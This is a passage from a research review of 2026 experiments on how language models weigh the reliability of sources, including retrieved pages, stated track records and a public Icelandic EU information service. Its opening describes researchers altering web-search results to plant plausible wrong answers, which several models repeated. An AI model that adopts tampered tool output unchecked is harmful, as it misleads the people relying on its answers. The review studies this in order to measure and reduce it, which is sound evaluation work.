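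Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the SMeL Test on models from 2026, so its results describe systems that are well over a year old. A related experiment suggests that newer models still often accept false information they find. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let models search the web and altered the results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the wrong answer about half the time. They repeated it in 33% to 40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

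This test is closer to the case of a single bad source than to a choice between sources. It is also harsher, because the researchers altered only the content relevant to the answer. An altered page from a respected site could still look like a page from that site, so a model that judged pages by their publisher would have had no reason to reject it. Yang and colleagues found that labelling search results as low in reliability made every model they tried it on less likely to adopt the wrong answer, but did not eliminate the problem. Prompts that told models to verify what their tools returned gave the best overall results, and barely reduced accuracy when the tools returned correct information. This fits Caulfield's preference for giving people steps to take rather than things to think about.

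### Stating how reliable a source is

In two studies from the autumn of 2026, the prompt includes information about how reliable a source is. The model only has to use this information, without having to recognize the source's reliability itself.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with one, such as "A source that is correct 20% of the time chose option X". Option X was always wrong and stayed the same in every version of a question. The table shows how often a model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. The last column shows the results when the hint used the words "a subject expert" instead of a percentage.

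| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% of the time | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 28% | 26% | 37% |

Gemma made the most use of the label. Its high figure for the 90% source isn't necessarily a fault, because the models got only 43% to 59% of the questions right without hints, and deferring to a source that is right 90% of the time would often be sensible. GPT-5.4 was hard to mislead at any level of source accuracy, but it barely distinguished a source that was usually wrong from one that was usually right. Qwen followed both equally often, and far more often than GPT-5.4 did. So a low rate of following bad advice doesn't by itself show that a model is using information about the source.

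All four models gave more weight to an unnamed "subject expert" than to a source with a stated 90% record. Claude's rates were 37% for the expert and 20% for the source with the record. Many web pages describe their authors as experts, so this preference may matter more for research reports than the percentages do. When the sentence said instead that most people who saw the question had chosen X, the rate across all models was 12.5%, against 41.1% for the expert.

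Some of the smaller rates in the table, from 1% to 7%, could be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switches to option X when the prompt contains only an irrelevant sentence. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could and required a single letter as the answer. In the SMeL Test, reasoning models did much better than others when sources conflicted, so the models Ravikiran and Vohra tested might use the labels better if allowed to reason first.

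Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, left reasoning on but used much smaller models. In their tests of stated reliability, they told Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B that a predictor was correct with probability *r* and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. They then told the model which option the predictor had picked, such as D.

There is a right way to respond to this. If D is correct, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If D is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3, because it spreads its errors over three options. A model that accepts the description should therefore multiply its odds on D by

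3*r* / (1 − *r*).

Odds here are the chance that D is right divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so the formula gives 1 and the odds don't change. If a predictor is right less often than that, its prediction is evidence against D. The researchers sampled each model's answers up to several hundred times per question to measure how its odds moved. The table converts their average results into multipliers.

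| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |

Qwen responded almost exactly as it should have when a predictor was described as 95% accurate, but went badly wrong with poor sources. When a predictor was described as never correct, Qwen should have ruled out the answer it suggested, but chose that answer 79% of the time, compared with 49% without the hint. Gemma barely reacted to the stated accuracy.

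Both models became much less likely to choose D when the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* D. They seem to have followed a plain statement but failed to work out what a low percentage implies. A description in words also worked better than a percentage when the source was bad. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds by only about 1.6 in both models, while the same hint from the user's dog multiplied them by 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. This favours writing guidance that says "this kind of site publishes false claims" over guidance that gives the site a score of 1 out of 5, although results from models this small are weak evidence.

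The experiment most relevant to research systems put the hint in a passage that looked like a page retrieved from a question-and-answer site. This alone made the dog more persuasive to Gemma, raising the multiplier from about 7 to 24, but made little difference to Qwen. Another condition added a warning just before the excerpt that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. Unlike the SMeL Test, this study compares the same prompt with and without the warning.

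The warning helped a lot. The multiplier for a professor's hint fell from 39 to 5.6 in Qwen and from 37 to 7.8 in Gemma. For the dog's hint, it fell from 7.5 to 2.7 in Qwen and from 24 to 5.1 in Gemma. But a model following the instruction would have had a multiplier of 1. Suppose Qwen would give a wrong answer 20% of the time without any hint. With the average multipliers, an excerpt quoting a professor in favour of that answer would raise this to about 91%, or to about 58% with the warning.

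Guo and colleagues say it is still unclear whether much larger models respond to hints in the same way. The answers were also single letters rather than passages of a report. The warning was easier to follow than any source-evaluation guidance could be, because it appeared right beside the excerpt and labelled that particular text as untrusted. The writer of a research brief can't do that, because the system hasn't found its sources yet. The brief can only describe what a bad source looks like, and the system then has to identify one among its search results and still apply that judgement when it writes.

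## Experiments that add guidance and measure the change

Four studies from 2026 tested the same models on the same questions with and without guidance on weighing sources, which the SMeL Test did not do. The effects ranged from a large change in how two models used a source's track record when given a rule to a 0.16 percentage point gain in accuracy from an instruction. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies measured.

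### Swapping two sources' track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios about small matters of fact, such as whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In their main test, two observers' evidence points to different answers. The prompt also describes eight earlier reports by each observer that someone later checked. One observer was right seven times and the other four.

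The researchers then swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. A model that had chosen the upper cabinet because the better observer supported it should now choose the lower one. Their measure of use, the swap effect, is

share choosing an answer when its supporter has the better record − share choosing the same answer when its supporter has the worse record.

The scale runs from 0 points, where the records make no difference to the model's choice, to 100, where the model always sides with the observer who has the better record. To measure recognition, the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation which observer had been right more often. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

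| Model | Recognised the better record | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

This is the cleanest measurement so far of the gap between recognizing the better source and relying on it. All eight models could identify the better observer, but they ranged from completely ignoring the difference to following the better observer every time. OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Sol, but the newest of the three large Qwen models did worst, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

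The test conditions partly excuse some of the low scores. The Qwen models had to answer without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran on their providers' usual settings. The observers' current evidence was also incomplete (a photograph might show only part of the binder's label). The prompt included a trusted record from earlier in the day, and a model that never switched may have been relying on it.

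Recognition was also shallower than the 99.5% figure suggests. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.8-27B said so at most 3% of the time. In a follow-up test, it gave both exact counts correctly in only 36% of cases. GPT-5.4, however, got 95% of the individual counts right and still hardly used them.

In another part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether two reports came from separate pieces of original evidence or from the same one. This changed its choices by 70 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. The habit is valuable for research reports, since several blogs often repeat one figure. GPT-6 Sol, the best model on track records, showed an effect of less than 1 point in the same comparison, though it showed 42 points in a simpler version. A model can evidently be good at one part of source evaluation and poor at another, and a single score for "using source quality"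 would hide that.

### Five versions of the same prompt

Zhang and colleagues next tried to close the gap. They took three Qwen models and gave each of them all 500 scenarios in five versions. The original version had no additions. The other four each inserted some text just before the final question:

- *Padding* had headings and source labels but no useful facts, and was about as long as the ledger described below.
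- *Facts restated* repeated the relevant facts in a paragraph, including the track records, the quality of the current evidence, where each report came from and when the events happened.
- *Facts organised* set out the same facts as a ledger, arranged by source.
- *Rule added* was the ledger followed by a short rule on how to weigh evidence.

| Version | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
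| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Padding | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Rule added | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The figures are swap effects in points. In the two larger models, repeating the facts helped, arranging them neatly made little difference, and adding the rule raised the effect by another 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. The effect also appeared in the 80 scenarios with more natural wording, where both models reached over 60 points with the rule.

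The rule was the same for every scenario and didn't favour either answer. It told the model to "consider the historical reliability of each source", the quality of the current evidence, whether several reports had independent origins, and when the events took place. Repeated reports of the same evidence "should not be treated as independent corroboration", and the order of the text alone shouldn't decide the answer.

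The rule added an instruction to count the observers' track records when choosing an answer, but no information about the observers. The track records were already in the prompt twice, and the models could already say which was better. A 27B model could probably have written that instruction itself if asked for advice on weighing conflicting reports, although nobody tested this. This result is the closest evidence in this area to what Lawsen had in mind, because a few general sentences changed what the models did with facts they already had.

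Research reports may not show the same jump, for several reasons. The rule lists exactly the things that the benchmark varies, with track records first, whereas a general guide to sources covers many points that may not matter for a given claim. The researchers also never tested the rule without the ledger, so it may have worked only because a list of track records was right above it. Web pages don't come with such a list. Placing the rule right before the question probably helped too, whereas guidance in a research brief comes long before the sources.

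The test also left out Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the largest gap. In an earlier experiment, adding the exact counts to the end of the prompt raised the swap effect to about 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at 0 in Qwen3.8-27B.

The 9B model could identify the better track record about 86% of the time, yet no version of the prompt made it use the records. Adding the rule did increase the difference that separate origins made to its choices, from 36 to 58 points. The model therefore followed the part of the rule about independent evidence but not the part about track records, and the study doesn't explain why.

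Padding that contained no relevant facts still changed how much presentation order influenced the models. The influence fell from 42 points to 16 and from 27 to 12 in the two 27B models, but rose from 17 to 35 in the 9B model. If an experiment on research reports had no padding control, a change like this could easily be mistaken for an effect of the guidance.

### When the model has to supply the judgement

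The prompts in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios describe how reliable each source has been, which a research system usually has to work out for itself. Learn2Discern, the benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests this harder case by giving the model only the name of a real news site.

The model first answers a numerical question, such as what the teacher-to-pupil ratio was in Angola in 1984. The researchers then tell it what figure a news site gives and ask what it thinks now. That figure is either correct or off by a factor of two or three in either direction. They used 132 news sites, chosen to include reliable and unreliable ones at every level of popularity, and ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

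*Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how far a model moves its answer and the site's reliability in Lin and colleagues' combined ratings. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for individual models, which is close to zero. The size of the move correlated more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), although both correlations were tiny. Larger and newer models did no better overall. For example, GPT-5 scored 0.03, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.06.

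The models might have been right to discount a user's claim about what a website says, so the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that the models themselves had found the figure on the site through a web search. Source discernment didn't change.

They then compared the plain question with four longer prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another asked the model to consider first whether its original answer had been correct. A third asked it to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, explain itself and then answer, moving its answer a lot for reliable sites and very little for unreliable ones. The fourth gave the same advice on how far to move but presented the task as Bayesian updating, in which stronger evidence shifts a prior belief further.

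Rating the site first raised source discernment to 0.089. That is a clear improvement on 0.03 in relative terms, but it is still very low. (The 0.03 seems to pool all five prompts, so the gain over the plain question alone may be slightly larger.)

The Bayesian prompt also improved source discernment, but it worsened truth discernment, which is the correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how much closer to the truth the claim would bring it. The models moved too far in general and abandoned correct answers more often, apparently because they took the prompt as encouragement to change their answers. Guidance to trust good sources more can have this side effect, because a model may respond by trusting all sources more.

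The rating prompt also let the researchers split the failure into two parts. The models' own ratings of the sites correlated with the experts' at only 0.41. When the researchers measured source discernment against a model's own ratings instead of the experts', it rose from 0.089 to 0.46. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that 0.46 is far below 1, and conclude that models also fail to apply their own judgement.

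The figure of 0.46 may overstate how much the models' ratings of a site influence their answers. In this prompt, the claim comes before the request to rate the site. An implausible figure might lead a model both to rate the site lower and to leave its answer unchanged, so the two would correlate even if the rating had no influence on the answer. If reliability affected the answers only through the models' ratings, source discernment against the experts' scores should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19. The actual value is less than half of that, which hints that 0.46 is too high, though rank correlations don't multiply exactly. Asking for the rating before showing the claim would settle the question.

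### Whether 1 is a fair ceiling

The comparison with 1 is unfair in the other direction, because source discernment uses the absolute size of the change, which depends on the question's units as well as on trust in the source.

A model that handled sources perfectly might move its answer 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way towards a claim, depending on which of four increasingly reliable sites made the claim. If the claim is 10 away from the model's first answer on a question about percentages, the model moves by 2, 4, 6 or 8. If the claim is 1,000 away on a question about money, it moves by 200, 400, 600 or 800. Every change on the second question is bigger than every change on the first, so across the eight trials the rank correlation between the size of the change and the reliability of the site is 0.49.

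The highest reachable score falls further with more questions. The same perfect model would score 0.10 on ten questions whose scales differ so much that the changes never overlap. The scales of Learn2Discern's questions are less neatly separated, but the questions mix everyday facts, opinion-poll percentages and World Bank indicators, so the highest score a sensible model could reach may be well below 1.

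The benchmark's own principles further lower the highest possible score on source discernment. One principle says that a model whose first answer is correct should keep it when a source disagrees. The first answer was correct in 36.5% of trials, and in those trials the right change is zero regardless of the site, so a model that followed this principle perfectly could not score 1.

So 0.46 doesn't show that models fail to use more than half of what they know about sources, and it might even be quite a good score. The finding that they barely respond to reliability by default is better supported, because the researchers also used a measure that avoids the problem of units. It compares two trials with the same question and claim, one from a more reliable site and one from a less reliable one, and counts how often the model moved its answer further for the more reliable site. Chance is 0.50,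 and every model scored 0.51 or 0.52. Ties count as half, and models left their answers unchanged in nearly half of all trials, so this measure can't reach 1 either. But a model that made real use of reliability should have scored above 0.52.

None of the 13 models is newer than GPT-5. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol behaved differently enough in the swap test that these results may not describe the best current models.

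### Preferences that repetition reverses

*Whose Facts Win?* examines one way a source preference can fail. The models see two tables about a fictional person that differ only in one detail, such as the date of birth. One table is labeled as coming from a source such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from an invented social media account. The researchers compare the probability of each answer with and without the source labels, so that a preference for the first table or for a particular date doesn't count as a preference for a source.

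The models usually preferred institutions to individuals, and among institutions they tended to rank government sources above newspapers. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern. Their behaviour mostly matched what they said when asked directly which source was more credible. The direct answer showed the same preference more strongly in 139 of 195 comparisons and the opposite preference in 38.

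The researchers then included the social media user's table twice. Every model now preferred the social media answer to the government's. The shift averaged 30 percentage points, almost as much as when a second social media user confirmed the claim in a separate table (34 points). When both users' names appeared above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's answer. So the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users who supported the claim.

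This could easily matter for research systems. If a marketing blog's wrong figure appears on six sites and the statistical agency's figure on only one, a model with a mild preference for official sources may still choose the blog's figure.

The researchers added a two-sentence instruction telling the model to identify which sources support each answer and "assess the credibility of those sources before deciding", and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This moved the models back towards their original preferences, and it worked better against pure repetition than against a second user who agreed. In most cases, however, it didn't restore the original order of preference.

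That is a weak result for an instruction that names the exact fault, but the models had no chance to follow it. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the next word and allowed no reasoning, so a model told to identify and assess the sources "before deciding" had to decide immediately. In Learn2Discern, when the prompt called for a rating, the model had to write the rating first. A research system has room for such steps, and the instruction might do better there. The tested models are also fairly small and old, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

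Training did more than the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with repeated tables as it had without them, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a government source opposed a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7. The training used newspapers and named individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model hadn't been trained on. The training made the model keep to its original preferences, whether or not those were good.

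### What guidance did for accuracy

None of these experiments shows whether guidance makes answers more accurate when sources conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence on this in *ConflictScore*, which mainly presents a method for detecting claims that some of a system's documents support and others contradict. To see whether the method was useful, they ran it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. Each question had two possible answers and came with ten documents from a Google search.

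One version of the prompt added general advice to pay attention to contradictions between the documents, think critically and "choose the most reliable answer". Another version let the model answer first, then showed it where the documents conflicted with its answer and asked it to reconsider.

| Model | No guidance | General advice | Shown the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
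| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The general advice raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Pointing out the actual conflicts raised it more for all four models, although part of that gain could come from a second attempt.

Liu and colleagues ran an extra trial, on gpt-oss-20b alone, that bears most directly on source quality. The model had to assess how trustworthy each document was before reconsidering its answer. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, a gain they call modest. TruthfulQA has around 800 questions, so this amounts to one or two more correct answers, which could be chance.

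The prompt for reconsidering already told the model to think about which documents were most reliable and authoritative, to consider their quality, recency and credibility, and not just to side with the majority. The 0.16 points therefore reflect what the extra step added to existing guidance, not the value of source guidance as a whole. The trial suggests that adding more guidance to such a prompt helps very little.

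One of the failures shows why such guidance has limits. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After reconsidering, it switched to the wrong answer, citing "multiple authoritative documents" according to which chewing gum was itself an offence. It tried to follow the advice about authoritative sources but couldn't tell which of its documents were authoritative.

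Liu and colleagues also ran the only one of these four experiments in which models wrote anything like a report. They gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for three paragraphs. The plain prompt had no instructions about conflicts. A "balanced" prompt included instructions to hedge and consider all perspectives. A "super-balanced" prompt had detailed rules, such as avoiding definitive claims unless the documents agreed and identifying which document a claim came from.

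The researchers measured the share of claims in each report that at least one page supported and at least one contradicted. A lower share is better, because a sentence that acknowledges both sides doesn't contradict either. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share was 51% with the plain prompt and 50% with both the balanced and detailed prompts. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 54% with the plain prompt to 52% with the balanced one, but rose to 56% with the detailed one.

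The measure probably understates how well the detailed prompt works. A report containing "one article claims X, while another claims Y" follows the prompt, but the method splits that sentence into separate claims, each of which contradicts some document. Since these prompts are about hedging and the documents have no known right answer, the experiment doesn't test whether models preferred better sources. It does show that the effect of guidance on a full report may be hard to detect with an automatic measure, even when the report has changed as intended.

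### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What the prompt added | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A weighting rule, on top of a ledger of facts | Swap effect up by 39 and 47 points in two 27B models, and by 0.4 in a 9B model |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | A request to rate the site before answering | Source discernment of 0.089, against about 0.03 overall |
| *Whose Facts Win?* | An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition | Preferences moved back towards better sources, usually not far enough |
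| Liu and colleagues | General advice to choose the most reliable answer | Accuracy up by 0.3 to 1.9 points |
| Liu and colleagues | A separate assessment of each document, on top of similar advice | Accuracy up by 0.16 points |

The large effects came from an unusually favourable case. The prompt included each source's reliability, the rule was explicit that reliability mattered, there were only two possible answers, and the models had been almost completely ignoring the track records. In the terms of the earlier worked example, recognition was close to perfect and use was close to zero, so guidance had the most room to help. In Learn2Discern, guidance had less room to help because the models were mediocre at judging the sites.

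Wording probably matters too. The rule that worked best named the specific features of the evidence to consider, and the request to rate a site made the model judge it before answering. Advice to be careful and choose the most reliable answer did neither and had small effects, much like Pradhan and Goley's general reminder to be critical. But these prompts were given to different models on different tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to wording. In the one study that directly compared short and detailed guidance, the detailed version wasn't reliably better.

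Guidance of this kind may be most useful for models in a middle range of capability, which can follow a rule but don't apply it unprompted. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 27B models responded to the rule on track records and the 9B model did not. GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, already follows the better track record every time, so the rule could not improve its results. Three models from one family are too few to establish that guidance helps mid-range models most.

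The outcomes also differ in kind. Most of these experiments measured sensitivity, meaning how much a model's answer depends on the source. Accuracy is what the reader of a report cares about, and the relationship between the two depends on something that guidance doesn't control. Suppose two sources disagree, either answer is equally likely beforehand, and the source that the model regards as better is right with probability *r*. If *s* is the swap effect written as a fraction, the model's accuracy over both versions of the scenario is

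0.5 + *s* × (*r* − 0.5).

If the track records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios are a reliable guide to the current dispute, *r* is 7/8. (The weaker observer, right four times in eight, is no better than a coin toss.) Raising the swap effect from 25 to 64 points, as the rule did for Qwen3.5-27B, would then increase accuracy from about 59% to 74%. This gain is hypothetical because the scenarios don't specify who was right.

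| Chance that the preferred source is right | Accuracy at a swap effect of 25 points | Accuracy at 64 points |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 59% | 74% |
| 55% | 51% | 53% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% |

In the second row, the same large change in behaviour improves results by two percentage points. In the third, where the source that looks better is usually wrong, the guidance makes them worse. This could happen when a reputable newspaper wrongly summarises a technical report that a specialist's blog quotes correctly.

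Learn2Discern builds in a version of the 50% case. Four out of five of its claims are false, whichever site they come from, so that reliability and truth vary independently. That was a reasonable way to separate the two, but a model that learned to trust reliable sites more would score higher on source discernment without answering more accurately. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether guidance on sources leads to better answers.

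Guidance can also make a model sensitive to things that should make no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, repeating one report without new evidence changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 1 point in the original version. The change was 17 points with the ledger and the rule, even though the rule explicitly states that repetition is not corroboration, and 26 points with the facts restated in a paragraph. When a trusted record settled the question, accuracy stayed at 100% in every version. Guidance therefore did not reduce accuracy in those cases, but there was no room for it to improve accuracy either, and a research system seldom has such a record.

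None of the four studies let a model search, and none tested guidance that a model had written for itself. They supplied the sources, usually two, and put the guidance close to the question. In a real research task, guidance would also have to influence which queries the system sends and which pages it opens, because a model could judge sources correctly and still fail to look for the right ones.

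## Experiments with systems that search for themselves

When a system searches for itself, guidance has to shape its queries and remain effective as it reads many pages of other text. More searching doesn't necessarily help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as deep research systems searched more, the factual accuracy of their citations fell, while surface-level measures of the same citations stayed stable.

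Better guidance has plenty of room to improve the sources that models cite. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) sorted 761,495 citations from search-augmented models by type of source. Blogs and social media made up 29% and private companies 21%, against 17.5% for official institutions and 9% for research papers. Some of the company pages were presumably the right source for their claims, but this mix is unlikely to have been the best available.

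### A list of trusted sites in a public service

The most direct test of guidance in a searching system comes from Iceland. The website Evrópuvefurinn, which the University of Iceland runs with government money but editorial independence, answers questions in Icelandic about the European Union. Before the August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, the service prepared to answer the public's questions with Google's Gemini models. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two setups, one in which the model answered from about 670 of the site's own expert-written articles and one in which it searched the open web.

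The web search prompt had a section on choosing sources, which listed nearly 100 domains that an independent fact-checking project, esbvaktin.is, had classed as "high confidence". The list covered EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistical agencies, foreign governments, scholarly sites and a few news outlets. The model was instructed to prefer these domains to "blogs, opinion columns, social media, aggregators, or unfamiliar outlets", and to cite political parties and advocacy groups only for their own positions. It could use other reputable sources for material that the listed ones lacked, and the software did not enforce any of these instructions.

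This guidance is unusually easy to follow because it removes most of the need to recognize sources. A model can see that a search result from hagstofa.is, the site of Iceland's statistical office, matches a domain on its list without knowing anything about the site.

To measure the effect, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer 287 questions twice, once with the full prompt and once without the section on sources. Almost all of the requests went through.

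| | With the source section | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed answers | 275 | 274 |
| Citations | 1,183 | 1,330 |
| Share on listed domains | 21% | 12% |
| Citations to listed domains, per answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Citations to other domains, per answer | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. With the guidance, the model added roughly one listed citation for every three answers and dropped between two and three unlisted ones. So part of the rise in the share comes from citing less. Dropping those unlisted citations without adding any listed ones would still have raised the share from 12% to about 15%.

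Einarsson and colleagues attribute the difference to the list, but they removed the whole section, including the warnings about blogs and partisan sites. The result is therefore more useful for judging Lawsen's proposal, which involves general rules as well as named sources. The researchers conclude that a system prompt "nudges retrieval; it does not govern it", and is among the weakest ways to influence what a system cites.

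The first half of that seems right. It is harder to say how weak prompts are in general, because the study reports what the model cited but not what its searches returned. If the searches rarely returned pages from the listed domains, 21% could be close to the most that any model could manage. There is reason to suspect this, since reliable material in Icelandic is scarce and 83 of the 287 questions were about the positions people take in the debate, which a statistical office or an EU institution may not cover. The model may also have seen listed pages and not cited them, which would call for a different remedy.

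The form of the guidance may have mattered too. A list of 100 domains specifies which results a model should prefer, but not what it should search for. An instruction to search the parliament's own site first for anything about a vote would have given the model a step to carry out, which is the kind of rule Caulfield recommends. A short rule had a far larger effect in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where both sources were already in the prompt and the model only had to choose between them.

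The ablation also measures compliance with the source list rather than quality. RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, isn't on the list, so citing it counts as a failure to comply. RÚV received 50 citations in each condition, and Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that the study's reviewers often objected to, received 10 in each. The list's news section includes a site of the European Movement, a pro-EU campaign group, although the same prompt warns against advocacy groups. Elsewhere in the study, a reviewer rejected an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

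The public version of the system used the same model, questions and search tool as the experiment, and nearly the same prompt. Yet it never cited RÚV in 287 answers, and it drew heavily on Útvarp Saga. Einarsson and colleagues identify only two differences: the experiment ran a few days apart from the public version, and it collected citations as a structured list instead of extracting them from the finished text. Some of the gap could come from how the citations were counted, since the experiment also resolved the search tool's redirect links to their real addresses. Unless that explains the gap, an apparently trivial change to the setup altered the mix of Icelandic news sources more than the guidance did, which should worry anyone planning a similar test.

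### What reviewers found in the answers

Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed answers from the public version, which always had the source section in its prompt. They flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web-search answers, or 35%. The rate per citation was lower, with 110 flags on 1,088 citations. Of those flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones.

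The written comments show that the model often went against the prompt's instructions. The most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet (17 comments) or was an opinion piece (16). In another 15 cases, the reviewer wanted a primary source where the model had cited a secondary one. These 15 cases suggest that some better sources existed, even if the search tool didn't return them, and that a different query might have found them.

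Nobody reviewed answers written without the guidance, so there is no way to tell from the 35% whether the guidance helped. The flags are also individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure how well they agreed. One reviewer accepted a page they had flagged in another answer, because this time the claim was about what people were saying in the debate, not about the facts.

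Answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question, stay on topic and read well, so a reader would have had trouble spotting them. But reviewers judged 47% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. An evaluation that scores only the text of a report could therefore miss most of the effect of source guidance, good or bad.

### Restricting the model to vetted articles

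When the model can use only the site's own articles, it doesn't have to choose among websites. Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of these answers, but that figure isn't comparable with the 35%, because the review form let them flag the site's own articles only as outdated.

However, the model answered the question in only 48.5% of the reviews, compared with 91.5% for web search. The articles date from 2011 to 2013, and when the model failed, it usually said that the material was insufficient, which is a fairly acceptable way to fail. The answers it did give were often better than the web versions. Reviewers judged 87% of them publishable with minor edits, against 72% for web search, although the two figures cover different sets of questions.

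One compromise is to use the vetted articles where they suffice and search the web otherwise. Reviewers saw both versions of 179 questions, and in 82 of them only web search produced an answer. A combined system would still have needed the web for at least 46% of these questions, and guidance on sources would still have mattered for those. Keeping the articles up to date would lower that share, but a general deep research system has no collection of vetted articles for most topics.

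These results all come from one model, one service and one political debate in a language with about 370,000 speakers. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's best model, and newer ones may follow such a list more closely. Searches in English would presumably return more pages from reputable domains, but also more marketing pages. The answers were also much shorter than research reports, so the model didn't have to keep following the guidance through dozens of searches.

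### When every source looks bad

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested what agents do by default when they find only poor sources. The researchers replaced the search tool with a simulator, in which a language model wrote one short document in response to each query. They could set what share of the documents looked trustworthy, what share were relevant and what share were factually correct.

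The untrustworthy documents were easy to recognize. They had web addresses from a published list of fake and misleading websites, and the simulator wrote them as clickbait. One on the composer Debussy began "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game". In a check of 50 documents, human annotators agreed with the intended trustworthiness label 96% of the time.

Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two datasets under seven settings, for 33,600 runs. Each could search up to 100 times per question. The table shows the results as the share of trustworthy documents fell from 100% to zero. All documents remained relevant and were meant to be factually correct.

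| System | Outcome | All documents look trustworthy | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Correct answer | 80% | 78–80% |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | Says it doesn't know | 14% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | Uses up its searches without answering | 32% | 63% |
| DR-Tulu | Correct answer | 60% | 41% |

Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search with rewards for correct answers, showed no visible response to where its information came from and almost never mentioned the quality of its documents in its reasoning. GPT-5-mini became more cautious, giving up more often at low reasoning effort and continuing to search at high effort. DR-Tulu, an open model trained to write research reports, mostly malfunctioned, more often ending a run without a properly formatted answer.

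The table is not a reliable ranking of the systems, because the documents were correct however disreputable they looked, so ignoring the warning signs did not hurt Search-R1. At high effort, GPT-5-mini ran out of searches in 63% of runs, so its share of correct answers fell from 63% to at most 37%. On the real web, clickbait sites are wrong more often than reputable ones, so caution would have a benefit that this part of the test does not measure. Search-R1's habits did hurt it in other settings. When every document was irrelevant to the question, its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79%.

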